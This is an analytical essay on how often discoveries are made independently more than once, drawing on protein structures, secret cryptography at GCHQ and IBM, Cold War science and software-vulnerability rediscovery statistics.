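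Scientists expect more competition on projects that seem likely to reach top journals. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Half read that it would probably appear in a top journal, and the rest that it would appear in a middling one. The first group put the chance that another team was doing something very similar at 72 percent, and the second group put it at 57 percent. The order is right, but both guesses are probably much too high, given how badly structural biologists overestimated the risk in the other survey.

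The other studies agree, though each has a weakness. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race, and Clancy notes that this held after allowing for how many papers they had written. Cotropia and Schwartz found that patents were more likely to block a later application if other patents cited them often, their owners kept renewing them, or they ended up in court. That could be because valuable inventions attract more independent inventors, because examiners know the famous patents better, or because more people try to copy them.

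The protein results apply to other fields to the extent that researchers there can recognise promising problems in advance and agree on them. Hill and Stein think this is likely in a field with a well-defined list of unsolved problems, and less likely where the aim is to open up a new line of research. Phone standards are the clearest example of a field with such a list, because the companies draw it up together.

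### Would anyone else find a lost idea?

If rivals are rare, an idea that one researcher abandons may stay undiscovered for a long time. On Clancy's figures, an ordinary idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being found each year, so 54 to 67 percent of such ideas would still be undiscovered after 20 years. For important ideas the yearly chance is 10 percent, which would leave only 12 percent undiscovered. He concludes that most papers and patents have no backup discoverer, while the most important ideas usually do.

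Clancy names two weaknesses in the calculation. It assumes the chance stays the same every year, and it treats all ideas alike. Both matter a great deal, as does the length of time the starting figure covers.

| Assumption | Still unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 67% |
| 2% in the first year, then rising by a tenth each year | 30% |
| 2% in the first year, then falling by a tenth each year | 84% |
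| 3% a year for every idea | 54% |
| 3% a year on average, from 1% for most ideas and 21% for a few | 74% |
| 2.9% every four months | 17% |
| 0.8% a year, from the estimate of reinvented patents | 85% |

The four-month row shows the problem with the starting figure. The 2.5 percent from Hagstrom's survey covers a whole project, while the 2.9 percent from protein structures covers only the wait between depositing a structure and publishing it, so the two measurements don't agree in the way Clancy takes them to. The wait is usually two to six months. If it is four, the chance of being beaten is about 8.5 percent a year, and only 17 percent of structures would still be unsolved after 20 years. The share still unsolved would be 3 percent with a two-month wait and 31 percent with a six-month wait. On these figures, a typical protein structure is closer to Clancy's important idea than to his ordinary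 one.

Going from four months to 20 years is a large extrapolation, however, and it works only if rivals keep finishing at the same rate. The dates in the Protein Data Bank allow a rough test. Teams typically take one to two years to go from collecting data to depositing a structure, which is three to six times as long as a four-month wait for publication. If rivals were spread evenly over time, three to six times as many teams should have been at the earlier stage as at the later one when a winner's structure came out. Hill and Stein's figures of 1,778 and 979 give a ratio of only 1.8.

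The shortfall has two likely causes. Some teams at the earlier stage must have given up when they saw the winner's structure, and they left no record. Rivals may also bunch together because the same new technique or medical discovery set them all to work at once. If so, the chance of a second discovery is highest around the time of the first and falls afterwards, and the 17 percent is too low. The data can't separate these two causes, but the test doesn't support a constant rate.

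In other cases the chance clearly rises, as it did for Mendel's laws. Someone who had measured the rate in the 1870s would have predicted the laws might stay lost for a very long time. New tools and new knowledge can make an old problem easy, or they can draw attention elsewhere. Clancy says he can't tell which effect is usually stronger.

Treating all ideas alike causes a different error, which is to overestimate how many will be found. Suppose nine ideas in ten have a 1 percent chance of discovery each year and the tenth has a 21 percent chance, for an average of 3 percent. After 20 years, 74 percent of the ideas are still unfound, compared with 54 percent if they all had the same 3 percent chance. The popular ideas are found quickly, and most of those left are ones few people are looking for. After ten years, the average chance among the remaining ideas has fallen to about 1.2 percent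 a year, even though no idea has become harder to find.

For the same average chance, more ideas are never found when some are easier to find than others. The loss in value can still be smaller, because the popular ideas are likely to be more valuable. If each popular idea in this example is worth ten times as much as each obscure one, the 74 percent of ideas not found hold only 39 percent of the total value. This fits Clancy's view that science and technology have a sturdy trunk and fragile twigs.

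The weak point of that view is that searchers can only crowd around ideas they can see are valuable. Hill and Stein could explain about 18 percent of the variation in how highly a protein's structure ranked for citations, using everything they could learn about the protein beforehand. Structural biologists surely know things about their proteins that aren't in a database, so they can probably predict somewhat better. Much of the remaining variation may come from luck or good writing, which searchers couldn't have aimed for. But some of it probably comes from importance that nobody recognised in advance, and for those ideas the yearly chance of a second discovery would be closer to that of an ordinary paper than to Clancy's 10 percent.

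## Discoveries made twice under secrecy or isolation

When the first person to discover something keeps it secret, others can keep searching and may discover it too. Publication might have stopped their search, leaving only one recorded discovery. The time between the two discoveries shows how far ahead the first finder was. Groups that can't read each other's work, because of a war or a closed border, provide a similar test on a larger scale.

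### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Distributing keys was difficult for Britain's armed forces, but James Ellis, who worked in the communications security branch of the intelligence agency GCHQ, thought it was obviously unavoidable. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible."

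Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report on keeping phone calls private. In the report's scheme, the person receiving the call adds noise to the line to hide the speaker's voice from eavesdroppers, then subtracts the noise. Nobody has to share a key beforehand, because the receiver takes part in the encryption. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether ordinary coded messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that they could in principle. He wrote up the proof in January 1970. It relied on impossibly large lookup tables, and Ellis was weak in number theory, so he left colleagues to find a practical method.

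Clifford Cocks described one on 20 November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends the product, N, to the sender. The sender raises the message, M, to the power N and sends back the remainder after dividing by N:

C = M^N mod N

With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient raises 18 to the 11th power, again takes the remainder after dividing by 35, and gets 2. Anyone who knows the primes can work out the power 11, and the method is secure because a very large N is hard to split into its primes.

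Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. They start with two public numbers, x and q. One person chooses a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other chooses b and sends x^b mod q. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, and both end up with x^(ab) mod q.

Academics in the United States published all three ideas within a few years.

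| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on two primes | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 10 August 1976 at the latest | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | At least 3 months |

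The two methods in the second row are very similar. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman let the recipient choose the power to which the sender raises the message, whereas Cocks always used N as the power. Ellis calls the differences superficial.

The third row is less certain, because Williamson wrote his paper two months after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had presented the general idea at a conference. Ellis says that Williamson had thought of the method much earlier. If so, the lead could have been up to two years and ten months, counting from Williamson's first paper on the subject, in January 1974.

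There is good evidence that the two discoveries of public-key cryptography were independent. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman didn't know of the British work, which GCHQ officially disclosed only in 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* describes the later release, by GCHQ's director, of two of Ellis's papers from 1970.

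The dates also hint at the number of searchers. GCHQ took 46 months to go from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while academics took ten months to go from Diffie and Hellman's conference paper to a method of their own. Once the problem was public, more people could work on it, and more of them would have known the right mathematics. But this is only one comparison, and Cocks might have come to the problem late.

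The overlap was also incomplete. Ellis says that GCHQ had not anticipated another public method, based on the knapsack problem, which Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented in 1977. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British didn't think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. He also writes that they didn't see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys, but this is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which begins with that problem. Schneier didn't know whether the US National Security Agency had made the discovery before the British told it, so the agency may have been a third discoverer.

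### Differential cryptanalysis

In the second case, the secret discovery came much further ahead of the public one. An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, revealed that the team had known of a powerful way to break ciphers, which they called the "T attack". It is generally known as differential cryptanalysis, the name Eli Biham and Adi Shamir gave it when they published it.

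The attack compares two messages encrypted with the same key. Write ⊕ for an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If a cipher combines messages a and b with a key k, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so an attacker who knows the difference between the messages still knows it after this step. DES then feeds the bits through lookup tables, which produce some differences more often than others. For one input difference to the first table, 8 of the 32 possible pairs give the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give 2. An attacker can chain such likely differences through the cipher's 16 rounds, then look for pairs of encrypted messages that fit the pattern and use them to work out the key.

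IBM's designers chose the tables to make every such pattern very unlikely. As a result, the attack on the full cipher needs about 2^47 (roughly 140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker. After discussions with the NSA, the designers kept their reasons secret, because the attack worked on many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries by publishing it.

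Coppersmith was describing events from 20 years earlier, but the design of DES supports his account. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) found that almost any change to the cipher's structure made it much weaker. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the designers hadn't known of the attack.

Biham and Shamir began work on differential cryptanalysis in 1988, and their first report, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, is dated 19 July 1990. IBM's lead was about 14 years measured to when they started, or 16 measured to the report. Their book says the IBM team kept the secret for 18 years, a figure that counts up to when the team spoke about it.

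Others were close behind them. Coppersmith finds some of the same ideas in Bert den Boer's 1988 attack on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and reports that Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in another attack on FEAL. So nobody published anything like it for about 14 years, and then three sets of researchers came close or succeeded within about two years. As with the rediscovery of Mendel's laws, the rate of discovery doesn't look constant.

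The most likely reason is that researchers had a new target, FEAL, which Biham and Shamir credit with motivating the first version of their attack. Before that, DES was the obvious cipher to study, and its designers had made this weakness hard to discover there. By defending DES so well, the IBM team may have lengthened its own lead. However, the published tables contained clues, and a group at Stanford had worked out several of the design rules by 1976 without publishing the attack behind them.

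As with GCHQ, the people working in secret didn't anticipate everything. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which needed less text. Coppersmith describes a design rule that would have protected DES better against this attack, but as far as he could remember, the team hadn't used that rule.

### The Cook–Levin theorem

Some problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. One is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Checking one combination is quick, but a formula with n variables has 2^n combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Computer scientists call problems with quickly checkable answers NP problems. In 1971 Stephen Cook, working in North America, showed that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a fast method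 for it would give a fast method for every NP problem.

Leonid Levin, working in the Soviet Union, reached a result similar to Cook's. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, gives an eyewitness account of the Soviet side. Levin lectured on his results in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971, and a journal received his two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), on 7 June 1972. Cook's work, and Richard Karp's 1972 paper extending it to many other problems, reached the Soviet Union no earlier than 1973. The audience at a Soviet conference on complexity theory that March hadn't heard of either.

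The two discoveries therefore came within about a year of each other, and neither could have prompted the other. But the two sides shared what Ogburn would have called a cultural base. Both built on the theory of computation developed before the Second World War, and Trakhtenbrot learned of Claude Shannon's American work on switching circuits from a colleague's detailed letter.

They had also taken different routes. Soviet researchers had spent years on the problem of finding the smallest circuit for a given task. Trakhtenbrot says nobody had proved this problem to be NP-complete. Levin's six problems only partly matched Karp's. Levin also proved that every search problem has a method that is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but this result got much less attention.

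Levin writes in *Hardness of Search Problems* that he thought the problems on his list were of narrow interest and delayed publishing while he tried to add better-known ones. He finally published partly because he was in trouble with the authorities and feared being banned from publishing. His adviser, Andrey Kolmogorov, agreed to support a paper on the second result if Levin also included the first. Levin believes the work would have stayed obscure without Cook and Karp, in which case historians might have missed the Soviet discovery.

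Trakhtenbrot describes another case, in which both sides found one result but only one side found its counterpart. In 1969 Mikhail Dekhtiar proved, in effect, that some NP problems have no fast solution even for computers that can consult a certain oracle, a hypothetical device that instantly answers questions of a particular kind. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay announced this explicitly in 1975, along with the opposite result for a different oracle. Together, the two results suggested that the usual methods might never settle whether ordinary computers can solve all NP problems quickly. Trakhtenbrot had proposed the conjecture that Dekhtiar proved, but he was confident that it captured the true problem rather than a variant involving oracles, so he had no reason to look for the opposite result.

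### What separated scientists worked on

Like the historical lists, these pairs can't show how often separated groups make the same discovery. Looking at everything two groups published while they were apart helps to estimate this.

The First World War divided most of the world's scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the separation partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on new journals. A German chemistry journal that took about 26 days to arrive before the war took about 500 days in 1917. Allied scientists then boycotted their German colleagues until 1926.

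After 1914, the share of scientists' citations going to recent work from enemy countries fell by about 85 percent relative to work from their own country. Citations to older enemy papers didn't fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work and not just refusing to cite it.

Iaria and colleagues then tested whether the two camps' research topics diverged. They used software that can recognise related titles even when the words differ, and compared each paper with the most similar recent papers from home, from allied countries and from the enemy camp. Similarity to enemy papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to home papers. If similarity follows a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a paper from the 50th percentile to about the 32nd. Similarity to allied papers did not fall significantly in the main comparison. The gap with the enemy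 camp was still 0.43 standard deviations after the boycott ended.

Scientists' topics drifted apart after the post was cut off, which suggests that much of the earlier similarity came from reading and responding to one another. If they had all been working through the same list of next steps, losing the post should have made little difference to their topics. The drift doesn't measure how often they repeated each other's discoveries, because two papers with similar titles can report different results.

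A low rate of rediscovery also fits these findings. If an idea has a 3 percent chance of being found again each year, the chance of a repeat is only 0.2 percent during a 26-day delay and 4 percent during a 500-day delay. The war could therefore have made duplication about 19 times as common and still left 96 percent of papers without a duplicate.

Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for much longer. Soviet authorities opened letters to and from abroad and required special permission to publish there. Borjas and Doran (2012) show in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that by the late 1980s the two countries' mathematicians had very different specialities. There were about 0.33 Soviet papers for every American one overall, but 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

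Borjas and Doran trace much of this to a few founders. Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up fields in Moscow that attracted far less work in the United States. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same in America for the study of manifolds, and Borjas and Doran say the work that followed was "never replicated in the Soviet Union." A mathematician with Soviet contacts told them that statistics was a dangerous speciality in the Soviet Union because it meant massaging sensitive data. The number of people searching in a whole field therefore depended on founders and politics, which had little to do with whether an idea was ready to be discovered.

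When the barriers fell, Americans found a lot of Soviet work they hadn't known about. The share of their citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled, and the share going to Soviet papers from before 1990 rose to about 40 percent above its earlier trend. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor then told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy takes this as a sign that discoveries made on one side often weren't made on the other for decades. The story suggests this, but it isn't a clear example of a Soviet result that Americans had failed to find, because Diaconis still expected to have to solve the problem.

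Soviet and American science were never completely separated, because American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but many Americans didn't read the translations. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had detected it in 1959, and English translations had already reported it. A published discovery can therefore be repeated if other researchers overlook it, so some repeats across the Iron Curtain are evidence that people missed earlier work, as well as that many were searching.

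These studies limit what we can conclude from the famous pairs. Cook and Levin were both asking what makes exhaustive search unavoidable, and they had similar tools. Groups like that seem quite likely to reach the same answer within a few years. But separated groups also stop asking the same questions, and then each may miss most of what the other finds. The pairs are good evidence that a discovery doesn't depend on one person once many people are asking the question, but much weaker evidence that somebody would have asked it.

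### Publishing patent applications sooner

Patent law provides a test with less secrecy and far more cases. The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. Since 2000 it has published most applications 18 months after filing. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) compared duplication before and after the change, measured by later applications that an earlier one had blocked. According to Clancy, the number of later applications with overlapping claims fell by 5 to 15 percent.

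That fall is one of the few direct measurements of forestalled multiples. Without the earlier publication, those applicants would presumably have claimed something that somebody else had already invented. But the figure is a share of overlaps, so it doesn't mean that 5 to 15 percent of inventions have a second inventor.

It probably also understates how much duplication is accidental. The new rule could prevent only overlaps that would have arisen between the 18-month mark and the grant of the patent. An inventor who filed six months after a rival still couldn't see the rival's application. Others could have looked up the earlier application but didn't. Clancy is right that longer secrecy didn't cause most of the overlap, but some of that overlap may still be independent invention.

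Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, reached a compatible result by comparing US patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the law didn't affect. Overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between more distant but related ones. Inventors apparently used the earlier information to avoid duplicating a rival's invention and to build on it instead. Publication therefore both prevents a second discovery and redirects the person who would have made it.

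### Which secrets become known

The lead times from cryptography are hard to generalise because secret discoveries that nobody has repeated are likely to be missing from the record. Ellis promised to mention only techniques that were already public, so every GCHQ discovery in his history had also been made by someone else. IBM's designers disclosed their work only after Biham and Shamir had repeated it. When the pair asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew of, he refused to say.

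This makes the known lead times too short, and the error can be large. Suppose that agencies reveal a secret discovery only if somebody else makes it within 20 years, and that the chance of rediscovery is the same every year.

| True average wait | Share repeated within 20 years | Average wait among the known cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 86% | 6.9 years |
| 30 years | 49% | 8.9 years |
| 100 years | 18% | 9.7 years |

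The true average grows tenfold from the first row to the last, but the average among the known cases rises by less than three years. From the known cases alone, it would be hard to tell a field where nearly every secret discovery is soon repeated from one where four in five go unrepeated for more than 20 years. The leads of 3, 6 and 16 years in the cryptography cases are compatible with any row.

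Other biases work in the opposite direction. The first discovery is usually dated from an internal memo or someone's memory, and the second from a publication that may have taken years to prepare, so the lead looks longer than it was. An agency also might not bother to claim a lead of a few weeks, because it makes a poor story. These errors are probably smaller than the error from missing secrets, at least where agencies can keep a secret for decades.

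As with Cavendish's papers, a fair test must also include secret discoveries that nobody else made. Collections of secretly held software flaws come closer to meeting this requirement, and the unpublished results of AI companies could too if the companies kept dated records and later made them public. For mathematics, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had an American counterpart. This sample would still cover only important ideas, which tend to attract more searchers.

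## Software vulnerabilities found more than once

Two reports of a software flaw can point to the same faulty line of code, and each report has a date. Unlike the historical lists, these records also include flaws that only one person reported.

Studies of flaws from before AI tools became common report rediscovery rates from under 1 percent to 22 percent. Most of the variation comes from who the two finders are and how long the second one has to find the same flaw.

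### Microsoft's security bulletins

The first careful count of rediscovered flaws was a reply to Eric Rescorla, who had argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* that hunting for flaws does little good. Rescorla thought software contains so many flaws that two people are unlikely to find the same one, as in Price's orchard when there are far more apples than men. If so, attackers would rarely have found the flaws that well-meaning researchers report, and fixing those flaws might even do harm by revealing them.

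Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, measured how often people independently found the same flaw, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft announced 288 flaws in these bulletins and credited someone with reporting 182 of them. People credited together may have worked together, so Ozment checked the shared credits against the finders' own published reports or asked them by email. That left 14 flaws, or 7.7 percent of the 182, with independent finders. Twelve of these had two finders and two had three.

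Ozment could date the second report for only five of the 14 flaws. The gaps were 6 days, 9 days, 45 days, about 15 months and about two years. The two longest were recorded only because Microsoft took so long to release a fix. It rarely took more than seven months, but three of the 14 flaws went unfixed for more than a year. A slow fix gives a second person more time to find the flaw, so the 7.7 percent rate partly reflects Microsoft's speed. Ozment thought the true rate was higher, because the company may not have credited every repeat discovery.

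### A private stockpile

Ablon and Bogart, working for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied secret exploits from a private group they call BUSBY. The group had held 207 of these exploits between 2002 and 2016. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treat its collection as a stand-in for an intelligence agency's.

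An agency would throw out a flaw once it became public, so Ablon and Bogart also estimated how quickly others find and publish the flaws in a working stockpile. They divided the 14 years into equal intervals and calculated the share of the stockpile that others had found and published by the end of each one, removing those flaws before starting the next. They report the median share across all the intervals.

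| Length of interval | Median share that others found and published |
|---|---|
| 14 years (one interval) | 40% |
| 365 days | 5.76% |
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| 30 days | 0% |

The zero in the last row means that at least half of the 30-day intervals contained no such publication, not that flaws are safe for a month. A median also gives no extra weight to very bad years. If yearly losses were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 percent, the median would be 6 percent and the average 10 percent. BUSBY's yearly figures were probably uneven in this way, since their standard deviation, 6.79 percentage points, was larger than their median.

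This helps to explain why the 5.7 percent doesn't match the average life of 6.9 years. The 5.7 percent describes a typical year for a stockpile of old and new flaws. The average life is how long one exploit is expected to last from its discovery, based on only the 127 exploits with good enough dates. The survival estimates are more useful to someone who plans to rely on a single flaw for years.

Critics object that nobody outside the project can check these findings. Ablon and Bogart don't identify the group that supplied the data, they published only summaries, and the data exclude 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. A company that sells exploits also benefits from evidence that vulnerabilities stay secret, and companies with less favorable records may have chosen not to share them. There is no evidence that this happened, but it can't be ruled out because the source is anonymous.

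A more serious objection is that Ablon and Bogart couldn't count the rivals who find a flaw and keep quiet, and that number is what governments most need to know. They used the flaws that became public as a rough guide to what a secret rival might have, which they call a weak assumption. The 5.7 percent is therefore better read as a minimum, although their summary describes it as the share that an outsider had discovered.

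However, the rate for a single flaw could be lower than the rate for an exploit, because an exploit may depend on several flaws and can stop working when somebody finds any one of them.

### Public bug trackers

Herr and colleagues instead counted flaws that two separate parties had reported to the software's maker. Their revised paper, from October 2017, gives these rates:

| Software | Period | Flaws | With a second finder | Rate |
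|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The overall rate is close to Chrome's because two thirds of the flaws are Chrome's. OpenSSL's rate is based on only two cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 to 12 percent. OpenSSL's records don't mark duplicates either, so Herr and colleagues relied on punctuation, treating two names joined by "&" as independent finders and two joined by "and" as collaborators. The records list only Mehta as the finder of Heartbleed. Counting Codenomicon as well would raise OpenSSL's rate to about 5 percent.

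The first version of the paper, published in July 2017, gave much higher figures, with 15 to 20 percent of more than 4,300 flaws having a second finder within a year. Herr and colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's tracker, which also covered the automated repeats and cases where one person reported a flaw twice. For the revision, they checked these duplicates by hand and counted only those reported by two different parties. They also limited the Chrome count to the stable release, the version most people use.

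Slides for a conference panel later that July give interim rates of 6.2 percent for Chrome and 10.1 percent overall. By October, when more records had become available, Chrome's rate was back up to 10.8 percent. With 1,798 flaws, the sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, so decisions about what to count affected the rate more than chance did. Android's rate stayed at 21.9 percent throughout, but some of its records came from an internal Google system that the researchers couldn't examine directly.

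Second finders usually reported soon after the first. In Chrome, more of them reported in the first week than in any later period, and only 10 of the 195 took longer than six months. In Android, the average gap was just under a month and a half.

| Time allowed | Chrome | Android | BUSBY's stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| 3 months | 9.5% | 20.2% | 0.87% |
| 1 year | 10.2% | 21.9% | 5.76% |

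Herr and colleagues dispute Ablon and Bogart's low rates, especially the one for 90 days. Both sets of figures could be right, though, because they are measured from different starting points. Herr and colleagues measure from the first report of a Chrome or Android flaw, when a second report is most likely. Ablon and Bogart measure from an arbitrary date, when many of the flaws in BUSBY's stockpile have been secret for years. By then other people have found many of the easy ones, so the stockpile contains a growing share of flaws that are hard to find.

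The flaws probably differ too. Many people who report flaws to software makers use fuzzers, whereas Ablon and Bogart describe private groups that take pride in never using automated tools.

### Testing the Poisson model on duplicates

The bug trackers also allow a better test of the Poisson model than the historical lists do, because they include the singletons. If all flaws were equally findable, Chrome's rate of 10.8 percent would imply a μ of about 0.22. The model then predicts how many of the rediscovered flaws should have at least three finders, meaning two or more duplicate reports:

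(1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ) − μ²e^(−μ)/2) / (1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ))

Dividing the chance of three or more finders by the chance of two or more gives about 7 percent for Chrome.

| Software | μ implied by the rate | Predicted share of rediscovered flaws with two or more duplicates | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 0.22 | 7% | About 20% |
| Firefox | 0.29 | 10% | About 30% |
| Android | 0.48 | 15% | About 30% |

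The model fails for all three. It predicts about 14 such flaws among Chrome's 195, but there were about 39. One flaw in the full dataset had 11 duplicates, and so 12 finders. Even at Android's μ, the highest of the three, the chance that a given flaw would have exactly 12 finders is less than one in a trillion.

Starting the count at the first report only lowers the predictions, to about 6 percent for Chrome, 7 for Firefox and 12 for Android.

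Miscounting could explain part of the excess. Some people submit the same flaw under several names to try to collect more rewards, and staff have to judge whether two reports describe the same flaw. Herr and colleagues warn that their count of flaws with two or more duplicates may be too high for these reasons. But for the model to fit, about 25 of Chrome's 39 such flaws would have to be mistakes, which seems too many after a check by hand.

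The natural explanation is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Chrome's figures would fit, for example, if 31 percent of the reported flaws received an average of 0.43 further reports each and the other 69 percent received none. About 195 flaws would then have a second finder, and about 39 of those would have a third. Real flaws surely don't fall into two neat groups, but the example shows how far the overall rate can be from the rate for a particular kind of flaw.

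Flaws can also differ in how long they stay open. If the maker fixes a flaw in two days, there is little time for others to report it too, however easy it is to find. Counts of duplicate reports alone can't distinguish a flaw that is easy to find from one that stayed open for a long time.

### More searchers, or easier flaws?

A larger study includes the fixing times needed to begin separating them. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected security reports up to September 2022, with 25,358 for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. They compared stable releases with development releases, the early versions that mainly testers use.

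| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside people who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to fix a flaw | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |
| Rediscovery rate | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |

Chromium's stable release had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and its flaws stayed open about 6.5 times as long. If the flaws had been equally easy to find and everyone had worked equally hard, people should have rediscovered flaws in the stable release about 40 times as often, but they did so only twice as often. Taken literally, this means that any one person was about 20 times as likely to find a given flaw on a given day if it was in a development release.

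That number is surely too high, because it leaves out Google's own staff and automated tools, which file about half of all Chromium reports and do much of the work on development releases. The outside reporters also weren't all active at once, since the count covers 14 years. But the comparison still shows why a rate alone is a poor measure of crowding. Testers remove many easy flaws before the stable release, and a much larger crowd then searches for the flaws they left.

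In Firefox, the stable release had more reporters but faster fixes, and these roughly cancel out. The higher rate for development releases is therefore also evidence that their flaws were easier to find, though much weaker evidence than in Chromium.

People rediscovered critical Chromium flaws most often, perhaps because the largest rewards attract the most searchers. Low-severity flaws came next, ahead of the two levels in between. Atefi and colleagues suggest that minor flaws may be shallow and easy to find. Low-severity flaws also stay open longest, 114 days on average compared with 28 for critical ones, which gives people more time to report them again. In figures that Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, the rediscovery rate was 17 percent for the most severe flaws and 26 to 28 percent for the next two levels. Counting only serious flaws can therefore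 raise or lower the measured rate.

The timing of the reports suggests that how easy a flaw is to find doesn't fully explain rediscovery. Atefi and colleagues calculated the chance that somebody else would report a still-unfixed flaw on each day after its first report. The chance drops quickly over the first few days, then declines slowly. They take this to mean that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

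Differences in how easy flaws are to find can't produce that drop by themselves, because their calculation keeps counting a flaw after its second report. If each flaw had its own steady rate of reports, the average for unfixed flaws would fall only if makers fixed the easiest-to-find ones first. This happens to some extent, since Chromium's critical flaws are both the fastest to be fixed and the most often rediscovered. But the early cluster of reports probably also means that something prompts several people to look at the same code at once.

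According to Ozment, many people may search for the same flaws at once because new code attracts attention, a new tool reaches them all at the same time, or someone discovers a new type of flaw and others look for more like it. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in image-processing libraries, after these had become a popular target. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody finds a flaw in a piece of code, many others start searching the same code. The same thing may have happened with Heartbleed.

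Ablon and Bogart found no type of flaw or software that lasted significantly longer than the rest, and open-source and closed-source software had almost identical survival curves. Atefi and colleagues found clear differences between types of flaw and between parts of each browser. The two results are compatible, because Ablon and Bogart's 127 exploits were spread over so many categories that they could reveal only a very large difference.

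### What public records leave out

Bug trackers record only the discoveries that people report. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may fix a flaw in as little as seven days, which leaves little time for a second report. Duplicate reports also usually earn no reward, so a bug hunter who suspects that someone else has already reported a flaw may not report it again.

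Companies also fail to record some repeat discoveries. Their own staff may find and fix a flaw without recording it, and when an outsider reports the same flaw, many companies don't log it as a duplicate. Herr and colleagues asked Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, among others, for anonymous records and got none, so their data cover only software whose makers keep unusually open records. The researchers expect their rediscovery rates to be too low overall.

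The largest gap in the data is attackers, who don't report what they find. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a part of the program where outside hunters rarely reported flaws. In Chromium, attackers and hunters both concentrated on the engine that displays web pages. With so few cases, it's hard to say whether reported flaws are a good guide to what attackers find.

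### Whether governments should keep flaws secret

Ablon and Bogart give arguments both for keeping flaws secret and for disclosing them, but don't choose between the two. A low overlap could mean that software has so many flaws that fixing one barely protects anyone, or that flaws are so hard to find that a rival probably won't find the same one. Either would favour secrecy. But even a small chance that an enemy finds a flaw may be unacceptable if the damage would be severe enough, which would favour disclosure.

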